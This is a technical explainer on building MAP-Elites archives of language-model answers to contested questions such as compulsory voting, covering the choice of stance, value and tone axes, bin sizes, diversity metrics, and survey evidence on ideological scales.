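# Choosing stance, value and tone axes for archives of answers to contested questions

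## What an answer archive is and what its axes decide

An answer archive is a grid of answers to one contested question, in which each cell is either empty or holds the best answer of its kind found so far. The idea comes from quality-diversity search, a family of algorithms that look for many good solutions that differ from one another, whereas an ordinary optimiser looks for the single best one. Researchers developed these algorithms mainly on robots, mazes and simulated creatures. The same method can collect answers to a question such as "Should voting be compulsory?" A large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) writes the answers, and a judge, which is a language model that labels or scores text, grades them.

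The axes of the grid, chosen before the search starts, determine what counts as a different kind of answer. An axis is a dimension along which answers differ, such as the position they take or how they argue. A bin is one interval or category on an axis, and a cell is a combination of one bin from each axis.

### Why a developer might want many answers

Developers often train a chatbot by showing a person a few candidate responses to one prompt, asking for a favourite, and training the model towards the favourites. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that this teaches the model what people like only if the candidates differ in the respect that people care about. In their example, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on faith, and others want a secular one. If every candidate is secular,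 people's choices can't reveal a preference for the faith-based reply.

Sampling the same model repeatedly does little to produce rarer answers. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses independently, at least one expressed traditional values for only 15% of prompts, averaged over the models they tried. When they used a single prompt to ask for four responses with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. So the models could write the rarer answers but seldom did by default. An archive goes further than such a prompt by reserving a place for each kind of answer and searching until each place is filled.

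Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, used such archives to train a model to write database queries. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected correct queries that took different approaches. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct outputs, while also training it, at a small weight, to reproduce the archived queries. On their main benchmark, the trained model kept 62% of the distinct correct strategies that the base model had shown, compared with 34 to 39% for four rival training methods. The result makes it plausible that archives of opinions could also be used for training, but doesn't prove it, because a computer can check a database query by running it and has no such check for an answer on compulsory voting.

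Which answers belong in the archive depends on what the developer wants the trained model to do. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define two relevant goals in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They also allow further restrictions, such as safety rules.

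An archive fits the first goal better. It holds one answer per cell however many people support the view, so it doesn't record popularity. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) prepared a data set with at least five distinct perspectives on each social situation, and rewarded a model for covering them in one response without repeating itself. After this training, a model with three billion parameters averaged 46.7 on their main coverage test, compared with 27.2 when they only prompted it for several perspectives. The method needs a good reference set for every question, which an archive could supply.

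For distributional pluralism, a developer would have to weight the cells using data from a survey or census. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) does something similar with separate models for separate communities, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States, weighting each model by its community's share of the population. This assumes that each model represents its community well, which the paper calls a strong assumption that is hard to test. A weighted archive would have the same problem, because one elite would have to represent everyone in its cell.

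Both goals have known drawbacks. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn range of reasonable answers leads to false balance, and that matching a population reproduces its common opinions, including harmful ones. A developer also cannot reach the first goal by training for cautious, centrist answers. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found a moderate negative correlation between coverage of viewpoints and political neutrality.

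### How MAP-Elites fills the grid

The standard algorithm for filling such a grid is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described in full. It needs two functions. A quality function *f* gives each answer a score, and a descriptor *d* measures where the answer falls on the axes and so assigns it to a cell. The search begins with a few seed answers, each scored and placed. Then it repeats five steps:

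1. Pick a stored answer at random.
2. Vary it to produce a new answer *y′*.
3. Score the quality of the new answer, *f(y′)*.
4. Measure its place on the axes, *d(y′)*, which gives a cell.
5. If the cell is empty, store the new answer there. If the cell has an occupant, keep whichever of the two has the higher score and discard the other.

The loop stops when the budget runs out or when the archive reaches a target, such as a given share of filled cells. The answer stored in a cell at any moment is called that cell's elite.

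Step 2 changes a robot design at random, but for text a language model does the rewriting. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), which applied MAP-Elites to opinion pieces, stories and poems, mostly put a few existing texts into a prompt and had a model continue with another of the same sort. Moussa and colleagues instead requested a specific approach that the archive still lacked. The descriptor assigns the new text to a cell based on what the model wrote, even if the prompt requested something else. If the prompt requests an argument from civic duty and the model writes one about equality, the text goes in the equality cell. Moussa and colleagues also followed this rule, which puts texts in the right cells as long as the descriptor is accurate.

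Two figures summarise how well a search has done. Let *N* be the number of cells in the grid, *F* the number that hold an answer, and *q₁, q₂, …* the quality scores of the elites.

coverage = *F* / *N*

QD score = *q₁* + *q₂* + … + *q_F*

Suppose a grid for the voting question has three stances, four values and two tones, giving 24 cells. A search that fills 18 of them at an average quality of 0.8 has a coverage of 0.75 and a QD score of 14.4. Another that fills 12 cells at an average quality of 0.95 has a coverage of 0.5 and a QD score of 11.4. The second search's answers are better on average, but its QD score is lower because it leaves more cells empty. A poor answer in an otherwise empty cell still adds a little to the QD score, so a developer who wants only acceptable answers needs a minimum quality score for entry.

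Definitions vary somewhat between papers. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports coverage as the number of filled cells, and rescales quality so that the worst elite contributes zero and the best contributes one. Mouret and Clune divide this count by the number of cells that can be filled. They note that a cell may stay empty because the search found nothing for it or because nothing can fill it, as when physics rules out a robot of a given height and weight. For text, a cell is infeasible if no answer of acceptable quality can fill it. We cannot tell which reason applies just from seeing that a cell is empty.

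### Stance, value emphasis and tone

Three kinds of axis are common for contested questions. Stance is the position an answer takes on the question. Value emphasis is the value or moral concern the answer mainly relies on. Tone is the manner of the answer, such as measured, warm or forceful, apart from what it claims. The four short answers below show how the three can vary separately. The answers and their quality scores were invented for illustration.

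| Answer to "Should voting be compulsory?" | Stance | Value emphasis | Tone | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Poorer citizens vote less often than richer ones, so governments pay them less attention. If everyone has to vote, everyone counts equally." | yes | equality | measured | 0.85 |
| "Yes. Citizens enjoy the protection of a common state and owe it a small effort in return. Voting every few years is part of that debt." | yes | duty | measured | 0.80 |
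| "Yes, of course! The rich vote, the poor stay at home, and guess whom governments listen to! Make everyone vote, and make everyone count!" | yes | equality | forceful | 0.75 |
| "No. The freedom to vote includes the freedom to stay at home. A state that fines abstainers forces them into something they may reject." | no | liberty | measured | 0.82 |

The measured equality answer and the duty answer would lead to the same law, for different reasons. Someone who doubts that turnout affects policy can object to the equality argument on that ground, but not to the duty argument. The measured and forceful equality answers support the same law for the same reason, so any objection to one applies to the other, and a reader who likes only one of them is reacting to its tone.

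Each definition needs more detail before anyone can build bins from it. For stance, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) has a judge label each response as yes, no, both or other. "Both" covers responses that give information from each side, even if they take no position. A stance axis with a single middle bin would mix these with conditional positions, such as support for compulsory voting in national elections only. For value emphasis, many answers mention several values, and the definition classifies each answer by the value its argument mainly relies on. The useful list of values also depends on the question. Liberty and duty matter for voting but may matter little for a zoning dispute. *VISPA* (2026) automatically selects the values relevant to each scenario and steers a model to write one response from each.

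### What the axes decide

Because of step 5, two answers in the same cell compete and the search discards one, even if they differ greatly in ways that no axis measures. The four voting answers show this.

If stance is the only axis, the three answers in favour share the "yes" cell, and the search keeps only the measured equality answer, which has the highest score at 0.85. Adding value emphasis gives the duty argument its own cell, but the forceful answer still loses to the measured equality answer. With stance and tone as the axes, the search keeps the forceful answer but discards the duty argument, which shares the cell "yes, measured" with the equality answer. Value emphasis and tone together keep all four answers, but only because the answer against is the only one that rests on liberty. If a measured answer against appealed to equality, it would share a cell with the measured equality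 answer in favour, and the search would discard one of them, even though they take opposite sides. A grid with all three axes would keep both, but it has many more cells to fill, so the search budget limits how many axes a developer can use.

The judge's habits also shape the differences that the axes leave out, because each cell keeps the answer with the highest quality score. If a grid has no tone axis and the judge scores measured prose a little higher than forceful prose, measured answers will replace forceful ones in one cell after another. The archive then looks diverse on its own axes but is uniform in tone, and a model trained on it would learn both the variety and the uniformity. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, asks which aspects of human difference survive optimisation. For an archive, the choice of grid determines part of the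 answer before training begins.

The axes also set how much room each kind of answer gets. According to *Quality Diversity* (2016), which set out the QD score as a standard measure, the method assumes that all parts of the space are equally important. That assumption is harmless for robot gaits, but on a political question it is a substantive choice. Splitting "yes" into three conditional positions while leaving "no" whole gives "yes" three times the space, which creates a bias even if nobody intended one.

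The choice of axis also affects how hard the search is. *Quality Diversity* calls an axis aligned with quality when moving to new places along it tends to lead to better solutions, as when a maze robot that keeps reaching new positions eventually reaches the exit. Stance is not aligned in this way, because an argument against compulsory voting is no more likely to be good than one in favour. *Quality Diversity* notes that most published applications use unaligned axes anyway, because these are usually the ones people care about, and that the search then relies on the quality score to make progress. In the paper's maze experiments, some choices of axis made good and varied solutions harder to find, and on sufficiently deceptive problems the search could miss the best ones.

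Coverage and QD score depend on the grid used to calculate them. Adding an axis for British or American spelling to the 24-cell grid would double the maximum QD score without adding any new arguments to the archive. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) deals with a related problem by projecting the output of different algorithms onto one common grid before comparing them. This makes the comparison fair, but it cannot show that the grid measures anything useful. Moussa and colleagues judged variety by a separate measure, computed from the structure of each query, that was not used to guide the search. An opinion archive needs such a check even more, because its descriptor is usually another language model's opinion of the text.

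### Where axes come from

Most commonly, a person writes the axes. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* sorted opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based foods by sentiment, from negative to positive. In *DéjàQ*, Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) kept an archive of mathematics problems as training data. They read through their problem templates and devised categories for each problem's setting, such as professional, economic or recreational. Anyone can read and dispute the bins of hand-written axes, but these axes miss whatever their author did not think of.

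A developer can also derive axes from embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that place similar texts near each other. Cells then become regions of the vector space and need no names. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) shows how a grid of unnamed cells can grow during the search, as the algorithm adds a new cell centre whenever a text's behaviour vector lies far from all existing centres. Distance between opinions is hard to interpret, since two answers may lie far apart because they disagree or because one is chatty.

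In the third approach, a language model proposes the axes. Moussa and colleagues gave a model some correct queries and had it draw up a wider vocabulary of approaches, including some absent from the examples. Experience in robotics suggests some caution. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) reports that a model can easily produce a descriptor that seems relevant, but that it is hard to find one that both drives the search and yields variety useful for the task.

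Several kinds of evidence help in assessing a proposed axis. Counting arguments give an upper limit on the number of cells a given budget can fill. Surveys show whether people differ along the axis, and observation of deployed models shows which bins ordinary sampling already fills. Labelling studies test whether judges and human readers put the same answer in the same bin, while controlled search experiments test whether a search can fill the bins with good answers. An axis may do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, people might disagree sharply over duty and equality when surveyed about each directly, but a judge might be unable to tell which of the two a three-sentence answer rests on.

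## How many axes and bins an archive can fill

The number of cells in a grid is the product of the numbers of bins on its axes, so it grows quickly as bins are added. For the question about compulsory voting, five stances, four groups of values and three tones give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 cells. A developer who wants finer distinctions might use seven stances, 19 separate values and five tones, which give 7 × 19 × 5 = 665 cells.

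A larger grid doesn't increase the number of evaluations a search can run. Each evaluation takes one call to the model that writes the answer and further calls to the judge that places and scores it. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* ran its searches for opinions and stories for 2,000 iterations each. Two thousand evaluations would give about 33 attempts per cell on the small grid and three on the large one.

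### Why some cells stay empty

An average of three attempts per cell does not mean three in every cell. Let *K* be the number of cells and *n* the number of answers, and suppose that each answer is equally likely to land in any cell, wherever the others went. One answer misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/*K*, so all *n* miss it with probability (1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the cells gives

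expected number of empty cells = *K*(1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ

With 2,000 answers and 665 cells, about 33 cells (665 × 0.0493) would stay empty. Another 99 or so would receive exactly one answer, which becomes the elite without being compared with any other. Filling every cell would take about 4,700 answers on average for the large grid and 281 for the small one.

Real searches leave more cells empty because answers don't spread evenly. If cell *i* receives a share *pᵢ* of the answers, the expected number of empty cells after *n* answers is the sum of (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ over all cells, which is lowest when all the shares are equal. The table compares even placement with a case in which 80% of the answers land in a fifth of the cells.

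| Grid | Cells | Attempts per cell (2,000 answers) | Empty cells, even placement | Empty cells, lopsided placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 4 × 3 | 60 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 × 19 × 3 | 285 | 7 | 0.3 | 39 |
| 7 × 19 × 5 | 665 | 3 | 33 | 251 |

The 80% is an assumption, but language models do produce some answers more often than others. Zhang and colleagues found that independent samples rarely expressed traditional values. The model also makes new answers by rewriting stored ones, so they tend to resemble the originals and land in nearby cells. Some cells may be impossible to fill.

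A search can fill far fewer cells than even placement would. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, searched for programs that steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version, they described each program by five points along the robot's path and used a grid of 59,049 cells. They ran 200,000 evaluations, or 3.4 per cell, close to the ratio on the large voting grid. The search filled 9% of the cells, whereas even placement would have filled 97%. Walls and the robot's limited speed rule out some paths, so part of this gap was unavoidable.

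A search can fill more cells than the formula predicts by requesting the kinds of answer the archive lacks, as Moussa and colleagues did for database queries. If half of these requests produce the kind requested, filling 665 cells takes roughly 1,330 evaluations. That leaves 670 of the 2,000 evaluations, or about one more attempt per cell.

### Fixing the number of cells in advance

Vassiliades and colleagues proposed a way out, an algorithm called CVT-MAP-Elites. The letters stand for centroidal Voronoi tessellation, a method of cutting a space into regions around well-spread centre points. The user chooses the number of regions, *k*, and the program builds them before the search starts:

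1. Scatter *k* centres at random in the descriptor space, along with a much larger number of sample points.
2. Assign each sample point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

The search then runs like ordinary MAP-Elites, except that each new solution goes to the region with the nearest centre. There are *k* regions whether the descriptor has two numbers or a thousand.

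In the maze, Vassiliades and colleagues compared this algorithm, with 5,000 regions, to an ordinary grid. They lengthened the descriptor by recording more points along the robot's path, and gave every search 200,000 evaluations.

| Numbers in the descriptor | Grid cells | Share of grid cells filled | Share of the 5,000 regions filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 73% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 46% |
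| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 1,000 | too many to store | – | 36% |

The grid searches filled about 3,600, 5,300 and 5,200 cells. So multiplying the number of cells by 200 mostly added empty ones and hardly changed how many different solutions the search found.

A developer could use a tessellation when a descriptor consists of many scores, but the resulting regions have no names. Suppose a judge rates the warmth, force, formality, humour and directness of each answer from 0 to 1. Five bins per score would give 3,125 combinations, while a tessellation could divide the same space into 20 regions. One region might be centred on warmth 0.7, force 0.2, formality 0.4, humour 0.1 and directness 0.6. If it stays empty, it is hard to say what the archive is missing, or to argue that the region should not be there.

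The method also has technical limits. Vassiliades and colleagues note that the user must know the bounds of the space beforehand, and that the sample points must represent things that can occur. Otherwise, some regions can never be filled. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, add that when the number of regions is fixed, the volume of each one grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Most of these searches rely on small changes to stored solutions, which then rarely reach a new region.

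### Coarse bins or fine bins

A finer grid also leaves fewer attempts to improve each answer. As a rough model, let quality scores be evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of *m* independent answers then has an average score of *m*/(*m* + 1), which is 0.97 for 33 attempts and 0.75 for three. A real search should improve faster because it builds on its elites, but that advantage shrinks when most elites are first drafts.

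Vassiliades and colleagues saw this effect in a six-legged walking robot. With a six-number descriptor, the grid and the tessellation both produced gaits of 0.47 metres per second. With 24 numbers, the grid had nearly 17 million cells and its best gait fell to 0.16, while the tessellation with 10,000 regions still reached 0.44. They explain that the search picks each parent at random from the archive, and that an elite in a small cell has beaten few competitors, so a huge archive does little to favour better gaits.

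They also varied the number of regions directly. For the intact robot, anything from 10 to 10,000 regions gave about the same top speed, and 100,000 regions gave a significantly lower one. They then removed one leg at a time and searched the archive for a gait that still worked. This time 10,000 regions did best and 10 did worst. An answer archive is supposed to serve readers who want different things, so it resembles the damaged-robot test, where conditions changed and a larger archive was more useful.

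In *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties*, Mashak, Schrum and Alexander (2026) evaluated about 2,000 molecules per run, a budget closer to that of a text search. They sorted the molecules by numbers of atoms and bonds, on a grid of either 100 or 400 cells, and rated each run by how good a set of compromises it found among four desired properties. MAP-Elites did far better with the coarse grid than with the fine one, where it came last of all the methods. A variant that can keep several molecules per cell, each better than the others in some respect, did best with the fine grid and poorly with the coarse one.

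The first result is weak evidence for using coarse bins in an answer archive, even though MAP-Elites is the standard way to fill one. MAP-Elites was optimising only one of the four properties, and Mashak and colleagues think the coarse grid helped mainly by letting the other three vary. Nobody has shown how many attempts per cell are right for text.

### Where to put the boundaries

If a judge scores each answer numerically, someone has to divide the scale into bins. The simplest bins have equal width. Equal-frequency bins instead each hold the same number of answers.

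Bins of equal width and bins of equal frequency can divide the same answers very differently. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers from 0 (against compulsory voting) to 1 (in favour). The model that wrote them leans in favour, so 600 answers score above 0.8, 200 score between 0.6 and 0.8, and 200 score below 0.6. Five bins of equal width put the 600 most favourable answers in one bin and leave three bins for the 200 lowest-scoring answers. Five bins of equal frequency divide the 600 among three bins and put the 200 lowest-scoring answers, which range from outright opposition to indecision, in one.

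Fontaine, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries*, developed a version of equal frequency that needs no data in advance. They searched for good decks in an online card game and placed them on a map by the average mana cost of their cards and the variance of those costs. After every 100 new decks, the program moved the boundaries to evenly spaced percentiles of all the decks found so far. The map also grew during the search, from 2 × 2 cells to 20 × 20, which did better in preliminary tests than a fixed size. After 10,000 evaluations, the decks spanned most of the range of cost patterns that the game allows. The experiments show that sliding boundaries work, but not whether they work better than equal-width boundaries, which the paper did not test.

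Fontaine and colleagues wanted a map that reflects how decks are actually distributed. That aim is a problem for political questions, because the distribution comes from the model. Sliding boundaries would give the most space to the opinions the model already writes most often. A developer could take the percentages from a survey of people instead, but common opinions would still get more space than rare ones. Moving boundaries also change what a bin means in the middle of a search. After an update, two elites from separate cells may land in the same one, and the search then drops the weaker.

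Equal widths avoid these problems but assume that equal steps in the score are equal steps in meaning. This isn't true for some judges, so *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* set uneven boundaries by hand. For stance, verbal definitions are easier to defend than either kind of numerical cut, because "in favour, with exceptions" means the same thing however many answers fall under it. Growing the map gradually is still worthwhile, since a search could begin with yes and no and split them later.

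### Values have no order, and stance may need a middle

Bin boundaries only make sense on an axis with an order. Values are a nominal axis, meaning that the bins are categories with no order. Equality, for example, does not lie between liberty and duty. The bins have no width to adjust, so the only way to have fewer is to merge categories, and someone has to decide which values belong together. Merging 19 values into four groups cuts the large grid from 665 cells to 140, but an argument from duty may then compete with one from tradition if both fall into the same group.

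A tessellation does not avoid this problem, because it needs distances. A programmer can turn each value into a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position, which makes any two values equally far apart. But the programmer still has to choose a scaling factor to combine this distance with the distance between stances, and that factor determines whether switching from equality to duty counts for more than switching from "yes" to "yes, with exceptions".

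Stance does have a rough order, so the main choice is whether to include a midpoint. A symmetrical axis with five bins might use "no", "no, with exceptions", "balanced", "yes, with exceptions" and "yes". Dropping the middle bin reduces the small grid from 60 cells to 48, but an answer that sets out both sides must then go in a bin on one side. A slight difference in how the judge reads the answer can decide which side, and the answer may displace one that actually takes a side.

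Keeping the midpoint adds 12 cells, some of them odd combinations. For example, a balanced answer that rests mainly on liberty and is also forceful is hard to imagine. The judge may also use the midpoint for anything unclear, from evasive answers to proposals that fit neither side, such as a tax credit for voters. An "other" bin, like the label in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, would take those answers, but it has no place in the order, so the axis would become partly nominal.

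### Scores from different grids

In the rough model above, the QD score depends strongly on the number of cells. If 2,000 answers with evenly distributed quality are spread evenly across the 60-cell grid, the expected QD score is about 58. If the same answers are spread evenly across the 665-cell grid, it is about 455, even though the average elite is worse, at 0.72 compared with 0.97. Dividing by the number of cells doesn't solve the problem, because it reverses the ranking, with the small grid scoring 0.97 and the large one 0.68.

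Kent, Branke and colleagues (2022), in *A Discretization-free Metric for Assessing Quality Diversity Algorithms*, make the same point about grids of different resolutions. They add that the QD score assumes a minimum quality of zero. If quality can be negative, filling a cell with a bad solution lowers the total. On one image task in Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's experiments, four of the seven algorithms ended with a negative QD score, lower than the zero an empty archive would get.

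*AutoQD* (2025), whose algorithm invents its own descriptors, uses the same remedy as *Dominated Novelty Search*, a common grid, in this case one designed by experts. Mashak and colleagues sorted all the molecules from each run into both of their grids. Including every molecule matters because the final elites from a 100-cell archive can fill at most 100 of the 400 cells in the finer grid. The fine-grid searches filled slightly more cells on both grids, so the choice of grid did not change which searches had the higher coverage.

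### Measuring variety without a grid

According to *Dominated Novelty Search*, a grid works badly when the reachable part of the descriptor space has a complicated shape, falls into separate pieces, has no known limits, or has many dimensions. Several measures do not use cells.

Kent and colleagues start from a user who asks the archive for a solution with particular properties. Let *G* be the target point on the axes, and let *θ* be a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the user minds a mismatch. A solution *x* with quality *f*(*x*) and descriptor *d*(*x*) is worth

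*f*(*x*) / |*f*_max − *f*_min| − *θ* × distance(*d*(*x*), *G*) / (largest possible distance)

For each request, the archive returns the solution with the highest value. The continuous QD score adds up these values over many random targets and a range of *θ*.

Suppose an archive holds a good answer in favour of compulsory voting (stance 1, quality 0.85) and a weaker balanced answer (stance 0.5, quality 0.6), and a user asks for stance 0.6. Each answer's score is its quality minus *θ* times its distance from the requested stance. With *θ* = 0.2, the first answer scores 0.85 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.77 and the balanced one scores 0.58, so the user gets the first. With *θ* = 1, they score 0.45 and 0.50, so the user gets the balanced one.

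On a standard mathematical test problem, MAP-Elites averaged 0.792 on this measure after 90,000 evaluations, and plain sampling averaged 0.606. An algorithm that uses a statistical model to choose each trial also reached 0.792, after 700 evaluations. An ordinary QD score would allow a fair comparison of such different algorithms only if they shared a grid.

Trading quality against distance is questionable for opinions, because someone who asks for the case against compulsory voting has no use for an excellent case in favour. Kent and colleagues also give a stricter version, which suits stance better. It counts a solution's full quality if the solution lies within a set tolerance of the target, and zero otherwise. On a nominal axis the tolerance has to be zero. If all the axes are nominal, the strict version equals the average quality over all cells, counting empty ones as zero, so using a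 method without a grid has no benefit for named categories. The method is more useful for graded scores, such as warmth.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, in work from December 2025, treat each solution as a lamp that lights up the space around it. If solution *i* has quality *fᵢ* and lies at point *bᵢ*, the brightness at any point *b* is

*v*(*b*) = the largest value, over all *i*, of *fᵢ* × exp(−‖*b* − *bᵢ*‖² / 2*σ*²)

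The Soft QD Score is the integral of *v*(*b*) over the whole space. The width *σ* sets how far each solution's influence extends. Adding a solution or improving one never lowers the score. As *σ* shrinks towards zero, the score approaches the ordinary QD score on a very fine grid, apart from a constant factor.

The integral is hard to maximise directly, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises an approximation that never exceeds it. Leaving out a constant factor, this is

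Σ *fᵢ* − Σ √(*fᵢ fⱼ*) × exp(−‖*bᵢ* − *bⱼ*‖² / *γ*²), with *γ*² = 8*σ*²

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The first sum rewards quality and the second penalises solutions that sit close together. Two answers of quality 0.8 at the same point score 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, so the copy adds nothing. Three copies score 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, although the true value is still that of one answer. The approximation is therefore poor for crowded solutions, and it improves as they spread out.

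SQUAD did well on problems with many dimensions. On an artificial problem with four dimensions, rivals that divide the space into regions were slightly ahead. With 16, SQUAD led, though its lead in QD score over one rival was not statistically significant. On a hard image-generation task with seven dimensions, SQUAD's QD score was 2,550 and the best rival's was 390.

Developers can't apply SQUAD directly to text, because it makes tiny adjustments to a solution based on the gradients of its quality and descriptors, and words can't be changed by tiny amounts. They could still use the Soft QD Score to assess an archive of texts, as long as the axes are numerical.

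*Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports the Vendi Score alongside coverage. The score uses the similarity of each pair of solutions to calculate an effective number of different ones. It is 1 if all solutions are identical and equals the number of solutions if no two are alike. *AutoQD* also reports a version that multiplies this score by average quality. The Vendi Score can disagree with coverage. In another of Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's image tasks, one rival filled slightly more regions than SQUAD (5.85% compared with 5.68%) but had a lower Vendi Score (3.9 compared with 5.5) because its solutions crowded into a smaller part of the space.

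All of these measures still depend on someone's judgement of how far apart two answers must be to count as different. The bin width sets this threshold on a grid, *θ* or the tolerance sets it in Kent and colleagues' measure, and *σ* sets it in Soft QD. When Hedayatian and Nikolaidis raised *γ*² from 0.001 to 50, the solutions became more varied and their average quality fell.

### Which distinctions deserve a cell

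Counting cells can show that a grid is too large for its budget, but not which of two grids of the same size is better. A search would probably fill 60 cells for sentence length, reading level and spelling more easily than the 60 cells for stance, values and tone.

Vassiliades and colleagues rejected coverage and QD score for their own experiments partly because neither measures whether an archive has the right kind of diversity for its task. They tested their archives by blocking corridors in a maze and taking legs off a robot. For an archive of answers about voting, the nearest equivalent is to test whether each person in a group that disagrees about voting can find an answer in it that they would choose.

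## Surveys of political opinion and the choice of a stance axis

Political scientists have long used general scales to summarize people's opinions on issues such as taxes and immigration. For a question such as compulsory voting, a developer could use one of these scales as the stance axis or write a new axis for that question. Surveys can inform this choice, because a general scale suits a question only if people's places on the scale correlate with their positions on the question.

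### Three designs for the stance axis

The simplest design is a single axis from "for" to "against" on the question itself. Another uses the left–right scale of party politics. A third splits left and right into an economic dimension, about redistribution and the government's role in the economy, and a cultural dimension, about issues such as sexual morality and immigration. The table applies each design to four invented answers about compulsory voting.

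| Answer | For or against | Left or right | Economic | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, because poorer citizens vote less and governments neglect them | for | left | left | unclear |
| Yes, because citizens owe their country a duty | for | right | unclear | conservative |
| No, because fines would fall hardest on the poor | against | left | left | unclear |
| No, because the government meddles too much already | against | right | right | unclear |

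On the left–right scale, the two answers about the poor share a bin although they call for opposite laws, so the search would keep only one of them. The duty answer and the small-government answer have the same problem. Using separate economic and cultural dimensions separates the second pair but not the first. Both general designs mostly sort answers by their reasons, which the value axis already does. The placements are also debatable, and four of the eight economic and cultural entries are "unclear" or close to it.

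Using two dimensions also requires a larger grid. With five bins each, they give 25 combinations instead of five stances, which would expand the grid for the voting question from 60 cells to 300.

A general scale does allow comparison across questions. "For" means something different on compulsory voting than on tax cuts, so a developer with archives for a thousand questions can't use for-to-against labels to check whether the collection tilts to the left. To check this, the developer could have a judge score the finished answers on a general scale, without using that scale as an axis.

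Labels written for each question can also reveal patterns that a general scale hides. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, used such labels for nine models on 24 issues. DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese company, sided with the Chinese government on Xinjiang and the South China Sea, while the other eight opposed it. All nine sided with Ukraine and with the Palestinians. One left–right score per model would not have shown where DeepSeek differed.

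### How closely opinions hang together

The classic evidence on general scales comes from the United States in 1958. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, compared candidates for Congress with a national sample of the public on seven issues, including federal housing, aid to education and isolationism. He was looking for what he called constraint, which Coppock and Green (2022) explain as how well we could predict a person's other opinions from one of them. The table gives his average coefficients, which are 0 when two opinions are unrelated.

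| | Among domestic issues | Among foreign issues | Between domestic and foreign | Between issues and party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Public | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Converse concluded that the candidates' answers suited factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many related variables to a few dimensions, but that the public's answers did not because they had almost no structure. Some associations even had opposite signs in the two groups. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to favour involvement abroad (0.35), while members of the public who favoured such aid leaned slightly towards isolationism (−0.17).

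The comparison is old and covers one country, and the two groups did not answer identical questions. Answers to single questions are also noisy. *How Democracies Polarize* (2022) notes that measured opinions become more stable as a survey adds items, so the public's opinions in 1958 may have been more organised than these figures suggest. But noise pulls correlations towards zero, so it doesn't easily explain why one would change sign.

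*Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) is a far larger test that covers the two dimensions directly. It uses 229 national samples from the World Values Survey, with 325,802 respondents in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014, and correlates three cultural attitudes with two economic ones within each nation. A positive correlation means that people with right-wing cultural opinions tend to have right-wing economic opinions too.

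| Attitudes compared | Mean correlation | Nations clearly positive | Nations clearly negative | Mean in post-communist nations | Mean elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality and social welfare | −0.027 | 15% | 38% | −0.088 | −0.004 |
| Sexual morality and business ownership | −0.023 | 21% | 35% | −0.078 | −0.001 |
| Immigration and social welfare | −0.046 | 11% | 47% | −0.109 | −0.018 |
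| Immigration and business ownership | −0.058 | 7% | 58% | −0.118 | −0.031 |
| Women's role and social welfare | −0.013 | 12% | 37% | −0.030 | −0.007 |
| Women's role and business ownership | −0.023 | 8% | 34% | −0.043 | −0.015 |

All six averages are negative, and for every pair, more nations are clearly negative than clearly positive. Malka and colleagues suggest that many people want protection in both domains, through traditional norms and a government that looks after them, while others want freedom in both. The familiar left–right pattern appeared mainly among people who follow politics closely in developed, culturally liberal nations, and it was weak even there.

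These correlations are tiny, partly because the measures were short. The welfare measure combined two questions that correlated with each other at only 0.22. A review, *How different are cultural and economic ideology?* (2020), describes the two dimensions as often moderately and sometimes strongly correlated, though it also reports that the size and direction of the correlation vary between people and countries.

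### What a single line loses

Suppose we rescale a cultural and an economic attitude so that each has a variance of 1, and let *r* be the correlation between them. We can then work out how much of the total variation a single line accounts for:

left–right line: (1 + *r*) / 2

protection–freedom line: (1 − *r*) / 2

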